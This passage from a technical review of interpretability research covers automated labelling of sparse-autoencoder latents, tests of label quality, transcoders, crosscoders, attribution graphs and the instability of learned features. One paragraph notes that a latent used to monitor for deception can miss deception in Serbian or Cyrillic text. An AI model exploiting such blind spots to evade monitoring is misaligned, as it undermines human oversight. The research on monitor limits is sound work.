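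The researchers compared SAGE's labels with those from Neuronpedia's method on only 120 units, ten from each of four layers in three models. When a language model used the labels to write text that should activate the unit, the average success rate was 0.59 with SAGE's labels and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's. When it used them to predict activations on existing text, the gap was smaller, with average accuracies of 0.71 and 0.64. The larger gain is on the task that SAGE itself performs while refining a label.

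SAGE can also keep several explanations for one unit, which is useful if the unit is polysemantic. Kopf and colleagues' PRISM also produces more than one description (Karne, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, 2026). *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split a first, broad explanation of a neuron into single conditions, grouped similar ones, and revised one description per group up to five times. This produced about five descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B.

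The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 over NeuronScope's own unrevised descriptions. The team compared the revised descriptions with Transluce's labels only through examples. The number of descriptions also does not show how many meanings a neuron has. One neuron in Llama received six descriptions, two of which were about the start of a comment in code.

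*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a latent's decoder vector to the activations of a language model while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation. The researchers trained the model's later layers on 12,000 to 48,000 latents that already had good labels, and it learned to label latents it had not seen. Once trained, the model can label a latent without a search through text for passages or a separate explainer.

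With Gemma 3 27B and a dictionary from layer 16, 52% of the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on an ordinary test set. Agreement was about 25% for layer 53 and about 5% for a late layer of the 1B model. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because the model learned from labels that describe activating passages and may reproduce those labels' mistakes. The decoder vector also contains no direct information about when the latent fires.

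### Labels that claim too much or fit too many latents

A label such as "violent content" names a concept without restricting it to one language. Karne tested whether the latents match such labels using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a text from one alphabet to the other changes only the script.

For each of 300 sentences, Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. On the Serbian version, these latents failed to fire up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also missed Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script, and the difference between languages grew in later layers. Someone using such a latent to monitor for deception could therefore miss deception in Serbian, and the label would not show this limitation.

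The factor of four is probably too high for latents in general. Karne chose latents that fired on the English original, which favours English paraphrases, and recorded activations only at the last token, which may have missed latents that fired earlier in the sentence. Neither problem obviously explains the difference between the two scripts.

A label can also be correct without identifying the latent. McCann examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. On average, someone who knew only the label would still have the equivalent of about seven latents to choose from. The researchers' notes included distinctions that the labels left out. For example, they noted that one of the "plural nouns"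 latents fires in algebra.

These figures come from one collection, in which many latents concern singular and plural. A model may well represent the same property in several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but did not measure this. Machine-written labels are often longer than the three words typical in this collection, so exact repeats may be rarer even if many labels fit the same latents.

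Detection cannot reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" may predict well when each of the 101 latents fires. McCann proposes testing whether the label separates a latent from its neighbours, the latents that fire on the most similar sets of passages. The judge sees one passage on which only the latent fires and one on which only a neighbour fires, and rates how well each fits the label. If both latents fire on plural nouns but in different contexts, the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge reads 64 passages. McCann has not yet run this test.

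### What a good test requires

A test should also give similar results when repeated. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means the scores repeat perfectly, and a value near 0 means they hardly repeat. Each cell lists Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

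| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall. Fuzzing scores changed when the same label was reworded, which weakens the case for fuzzing based on its agreement with human ratings. But when new passages were drawn, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as expected by chance. This may be partly because many latents have similar true scores, so a little noise can reorder them.

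Averages varied much less, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the type of SAE also had little effect on the scores, less than the choices in the table combined. If two papers report different label scores for two types of SAE, the difference may come from how the papers tested the labels.

Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for near misses and comparisons with similar latents, and the other failures call for further checks:

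| Possible fault | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The label fits only the strongest activations | Unseen passages from the whole range of activation |
| The label is too broad | Near misses on which the latent does not fire |
| The label fits other latents equally well | Passages that activate a similar latent but not this one |
| The label is wrong about the latent's effect | Steering at several strengths, with other latents for comparison and a check that the text is still coherent |
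| The latent tracks the concept only in some languages | Translations, in more than one script where possible |
| The score depends on chance | New draws of passages, a second explainer and reworded labels |

Running detection on 100 passages costs about 0.6 cents per latent with Llama 70B. Using three kinds of negative passages and five draws of each would raise this to about 9 cents, or $1.4 million for 16 million latents. A random sample of latents is enough to estimate the average quality of a dictionary's labels. Anyone relying on a particular latent has to test its label, but even the full set of tests is cheap for a single latent.

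## 2024–2025: features that describe a layer's computation

An accurate label for an SAE latent describes when the latent fires or what its firing does, but not how the model computed its value. Suppose one SAE has a latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer, and another has a latent that responds to surnames just after it. Researchers can remove the first latent on one sentence and see the second weaken. But the layer between them has thousands of neurons, and which ones are active depends on the rest of the sentence, so the result holds only for that sentence. On other text, English surnames might activate the second latent, or the Polish-surname latent might have no effect on it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use an example like this to argue that SAEs cannot describe what an MLP does across all inputs.

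### Transcoders

Their solution was the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored in detail. It has the same two halves as an SAE but a different target. It receives the MLP's input *x*, and training compares its output, TC(x), with the MLP's output instead of with *x*:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the latents' activations. The result is a much wider MLP with few active units, which can stand in for the original. Each latent reads one direction of the residual stream, its encoder vector *e*, and writes along another, its decoder vector *d*. Latent *i* in an early layer therefore contributes

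zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to latent *j* in a later layer at the same token. If latent *i* has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to latent *j*'s value before the ReLU. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is a fixed number that researchers can compute from the weights alone.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much these connections reveal by trying to work out what latents in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any text that activates them. One latent received strong contributions from a semicolon latent at the current token, a year latent just before it, a surname latent before that, and an opening-bracket latent further back. They guessed that it fires on semicolons between citations. They then looked up the passages that activate it most strongly and found text such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

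Transcoder latents are at least as easy to label as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern for 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, which is too small a difference to mean much. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger one with automated tests on about 500 latents per dictionary. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a matrix W_skip that maps the input directly to the output. The latents then only have to account for what this linear map misses:

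f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Each cell in the table gives the SAE first and the skip transcoder second, both with 32 active latents.

| Model | Fuzzing | Detection | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6%, 86.4% | 70.2%, 80.9% | 1.10%, 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4%, 89.5% | 72.7%, 83.8% | 0.49%, 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2%, 85.7% | 71.7%, 79.4% | 1.50%, 1.00% |
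| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5%, 84.6% | 75.8%, 79.6% | 1.60%, 0.53% |

Some of the transcoders' advantage in label scores may come from encoding the MLP's input. These SAEs encode its output, whereas the SAE in the blind comparison encoded its input, as a transcoder does, and scored nearly as well. The lower loss depends on the skip connection, since a plain transcoder raised the loss on Pythia-160M by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. The skip matrix therefore computes part of the layer's output, and no latent describes that part.

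*Sparse Transformer*, the 2026 study of a language model with sparse neurons, provides a test with a known answer. The researchers could compare the learned dictionaries with the real one, the 8,192 units in each of the model's MLPs. *Sparse Transformer* reports that transcoders beat SAEs on every measure in every setting, although SAEs have the easier task, since they see the output they must reproduce. This is better evidence than label scores, but it comes from layers that, unlike ordinary MLPs, have exactly the form of a transcoder.

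### Crosscoders

Because the residual stream carries information forward, one feature can persist through many layers, and SAEs trained separately on each layer will learn it again each time. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dictionary that several layers can share. Each crosscoder latent has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each layer.

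Two models can share a dictionary in the same way. For a base model and the chat model made from it by fine-tuning, the reconstructions are

base: f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

chat: f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

plus an offset for each. If training shrinks a latent's base vector to zero, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has. This could give researchers a list of what fine-tuning added without their having to guess what to look for.

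Many of these "chat-only" latents were artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues traced them to the L1 penalty in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). This penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the combined length of its two decoder vectors. Suppose a feature occurs alone, with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and its latent has an activation of 1. With λ = 0.4, the penalty shortens each vector by up to λ/2 = 0.2, just as it reduced the activations of an SAE. The chat model's vector then has length 1.8 and the base model's has length 0, even though the base model has the feature.

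The crosscoder can also learn two latents for one shared feature, one for each model. The L1 penalty only adds up lengths, so it is no larger for two separate latents than for a shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they found the scale at which each chat-only latent's contribution best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, many of which failed this kind of test. A BatchTopK crosscoder was almost free of both problems. It does not penalise length, and a duplicated feature would use up two of its limited number of active latents.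 The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents included ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal.

Latents exclusive to one model can still be hard to label. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to fire more often than shared latents, and on less closely related things. In 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and *Delta-Crosscoder* adapted crosscoder training to models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose.

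### From a prompt to a graph

In March 2025, Anthropic combined transcoders with the idea of writing to several layers. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

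where a₁ holds the activations of the first layer's latents and D₁→ℓ their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. The largest dictionaries had 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the larger one to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised the answer.

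The method begins by replacing all of the model's MLPs with the transcoder, which only roughly approximates them. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

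To match the original model exactly on the prompt under study, the researchers add the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction. They cannot interpret these error terms, but the terms show how much the latents miss. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run, so each latent has a linear effect on the inputs of later latents.

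The next step is to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The strength of an edge from one latent to another equals the first latent's activation times the combined weight of all direct paths between them, including paths through attention heads. The strengths of the edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation threshold.

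Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1, put them in a matrix *A*, and compute

A + A² + A³ + …

The first term counts direct influence, the second counts paths with two edges, and so on. A path whose edges have weights 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

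People then label the remaining latents and group those with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable. They found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough. In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which promotes "Austin". A "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" group.

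These results describe the replacement model, so the last step is to test them by intervening in Haiku itself. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" group, "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the latents for California. Suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" on the original prompt made the model answer "Sacramento".

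The swap is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. The effects on other latents are weaker evidence, because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that any direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave more weight to changes in the model's output.

### When the graphs fail

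Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those. One common obstacle is that the graphs hold attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but cannot explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because "Aunt" came before it.

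Latents can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. The latents became more specific as the dictionary grew, so people have to do more grouping.

The researchers could check their labels for addition latents by testing each latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when it fired. Many of the labels they had based on ordinary passages were wrong. For example, they had labelled one latent as firing on any sum that ends in 5, but it fired only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. Most latents can't be checked this way because they have no such complete set of inputs.

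Reading connections directly from the weights was also harder than the transcoder formula suggests. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so two latents that never fire together can still have a large dot product. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents fire together removes many of these meaningless connections, but it also hides cases where one latent keeps another switched off.

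A cross-layer transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. Collapsing the chain makes graphs easier to read, but the original model may use it. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences then grew from layer to layer.

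Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs for open models.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts instead of training a substitute for its layers. The first version, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, worked on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

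W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

each of which reads one direction *v* and writes along one direction *u*. A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's output to stay the same when the unneeded pieces are weakened or removed in any combination. The combinations include ones that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

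This requirement makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many near-copies. If only one copy counted as needed on each token, removing all the others would preserve the output, but leaving some in would make it too large. The number of working pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the number available increased eightfold, whereas the number of working latents in transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

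The main decomposition had 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were in use, though that figure comes from a slightly different count, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The decomposition also covers attention. One pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and removing one of them sharply reduced that attention.

The model loses accuracy when it runs with only the needed pieces, predicting text about as well as it did after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search also finds combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that ruin the output when weakened. A post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but results from a 67-million-parameter model are weak evidence for that.

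### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

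For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with all other units fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string.

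The researchers also used a circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few labels or graphs have predicted a mistake that nobody had yet seen.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark unit and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type of quotation mark.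 They call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

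## 2024–2026: do sparse autoencoders find the model's own units?

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all describe a model in terms of learned latents, so what they reveal depends on whether the model uses those units. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain exactly the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope precise by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If SAEs found canonical units, retraining with a different random seed would give the same latents, and a larger dictionary would add missing features without changing the existing ones.

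### Splitting and absorption

Latents often become more specific as a dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting. In Bricken's one-layer model, for example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because the new latents together still cover the old one.

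In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more troublesome variant. They studied how Gemma 2 2B represents a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a probe (a simple linear classifier) on the model's activations, then looked for the latent closest to the probe's direction.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

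Ablating latent 1085, the latent for "short", affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector, so the latent had absorbed the general first-letter feature.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions *p* and *c* of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1 on the word "short". Two separate latents reconstruct p + c perfectly with a total activation of 2, while a single latent along p + c does so with an activation of √2, so the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. The penalty falls this far only if the "starts with S" latent stays off for this word. TopK training also favours absorption, because it frees one of the *k* places.

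Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. All the features were linear and sparse, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so absorption can occur even when these assumptions hold.

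The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

The effect of ablating latent 1085 on "short" depended on the same direction that the probe had found across many S words. This is evidence that the model has a single "starts with S" feature, and so that latent 6510 is missing cases of it. It is less clear how common absorption is for other concepts, which are harder to check than spelling.

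### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to make absorption costly. They divide one dictionary into nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, and require each to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

In their main experiment, x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and x̂₅ all 65,536. (A further term revives dead latents.)

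Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If the "starts with S" latent stays off on the word "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If it fires, only *c* is missing and the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the word perfectly in either case, so absorption now adds 1 to the loss.

The comparison below is for Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents.

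| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | About 1.5 |

The two had similar label scores. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, a separate "Lily" latent appeared and the general one stopped firing on that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both, and its general latent still fired on "Lily".

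Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such faults come from a short-sighted training objective and that other faults may also have simple solutions. The nested loss, however, protects a general latent only from latents in larger dictionaries. If "starts with S" and "short" are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so absorption still lowers the loss. The team also tried drawing the group sizes at random for each batch, which avoids fixed boundaries, but the results were slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that every training run finds the same features.

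### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction if the smaller one was missing information, and makes it worse if both dictionaries already represented the same information.

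Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of the unmatched latents fires on "make sure". When it was on, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features altogether.

Larger dictionaries also combine features, because representing a blue square with one latent is sparser than using separate latents for the colour and the shape. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent in the original dictionary.

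It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check whether such decompositions make sense, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. GPT-4o-mini was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that many latents contain more general features, a pattern absorption would also produce. It does not show that the "Einstein" latent is just the sum of these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest may include a component specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity rule, so its units may not be atomic either. Bussmann and colleagues report less of this combining in Matryoshka SAEs, so the training objective causes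 some of it.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features. They trained both SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

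Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but making the SAEs larger reduced it.

Latents found in both SAEs had better label scores on average, but some of those found in only one were also easy to label. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that another run would find.

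Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2 to see which latents recur. About 52% of the latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results may come from this study's matching rule, which compared only decoder vectors and let several latents match the same one.

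Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. More training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. However, a new dictionary built from the latents that recurred most often across several runs reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one after brief further training.

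SAEs with the L1 penalty were much more stable. At about the same sparsity, 81% of their latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. A stable latent is not necessarily correct. Absorption lowers the loss regardless of the seed, so an absorbing latent could well be stable.

Although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space. To test whether this could explain the instability, the researchers generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct points in a plane about equally well, so different runs can produce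 different sets. The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a language model.

### Circular features and unexplained error

Some of a model's features may be two-dimensional. Engels (2025) reports in the thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, and that these circles affect the models' behaviour.

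If the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, and moving three days forward is a rotation of about 154 degrees from any starting day. An SAE can represent the circle with one latent for each day, and all seven may get accurate labels, but those labels omit the order of the days and the rotation that moves from one to another. The SAE could also cover the circle with three latents or fourteen, and no single number is correct. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Bhalla and colleagues argue that such concepts allow several valid sets of latents, so researchers should expect different seeds to produce different sets.

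SAEs can still help find such features. Engels discovered the circles by examining groups of SAE latents together. Days and months are unusually regular concepts, so these circles do not show how common multidimensional features are.

Engels also studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, which he calls dark matter. Gao and colleagues had suggested that some of it might be nearly structureless noise. Engels found that a linear function could predict a significant fraction of the error, and that SAEs of different sizes and sparsities largely failed on the same tokens. He suspects that the missing parts contain dense features, which are hard to represent under a sparsity rule because they are active on many tokens.

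The consistency across sizes suggests that larger dictionaries alone will not recover this part. The linear prediction is weaker evidence of missing features, because shrinkage can also produce predictable errors. If an SAE rebuilt every activation at 90% of its length, the error would be exactly a tenth of the activation. Engels also reduced the damage that SAEs do to a model's predictions by 30% to 55% by fine-tuning the surrounding model while keeping the SAE fixed, but the SAE then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

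### Random models and random directions

Heap and colleagues found similar label scores for trained and random Pythia models, though the scores differed most in the smallest models. In a further control, the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. In the other random models, a token always started with the same vector, and the random layers preserved enough of this information for latents to respond to individual tokens, which helps explain the similar scores.

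Labels for a random model's latents can be correct, so similar scores for trained and random models do not show that the trained model's latents are artefacts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their stability measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. A random GPT-2's latents could get high detection scores, but few of them recurred across seeds.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They trained one version with fixed random decoder vectors, one with fixed random encoder vectors, and one that kept every decoder vector within about 37 degrees of a random start. For a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the first two explained 58% and 60% of the variance, the 37-degree version 79%, and an ordinary SAE 85%. With a random encoder, only about 30% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents had label scores above 0.7. In a test that edited one attribute of a fact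 while leaving others alone, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored about 0.73, the 37-degree version did about as well, and the two versions with fixed random vectors scored about 0.6.

The near-equality thus mostly concerns the 37-degree version, which is less random than it may sound. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start. This is well above chance, but the vector is still far from an accurate copy of the feature. Two such vectors from different seeds would have a similarity of only about 0.36, below the 0.7 threshold for a shared latent.

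Korznikov and colleagues show that the usual scores barely change when a latent's direction is badly wrong, but they do not show that ordinary SAEs make such errors.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can use artificial data to test whether an SAE recovers the right features, and the results depend heavily on the settings. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 known features and gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. TopK's recovery rose from 43% to 99.9% when every feature was equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK recovered just 3 features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

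Researchers do not know the correct number for a real model, and the wrong one can be costly, as in the experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, where too many active latents cut TopK's recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found the same pattern in another artificial model and also measured the reconstruction error:

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Recovery precision |
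|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |

At a precision of 1.00, the SAE found all 22 features that the artificial model represented well. With 13 active latents, the reconstruction error was 34 times smaller, but the precision was 0.11. The setting with the lowest reconstruction error therefore produced the worst dictionary in the table.

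### A true set or one useful description

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task.

Others think that better training can find the true features. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues set a target for how often each group of latents should fire and adjust the latents' biases during training to meet it. They prove that a simplified version of this method recovers every feature when the data fit their statistical model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the practical version gave more consistent latents across runs than TopK. But Lamsiyah and colleagues report that its recovery on artificial data fell from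 100% to 3.9% when the targets did not cover the features' real frequencies.

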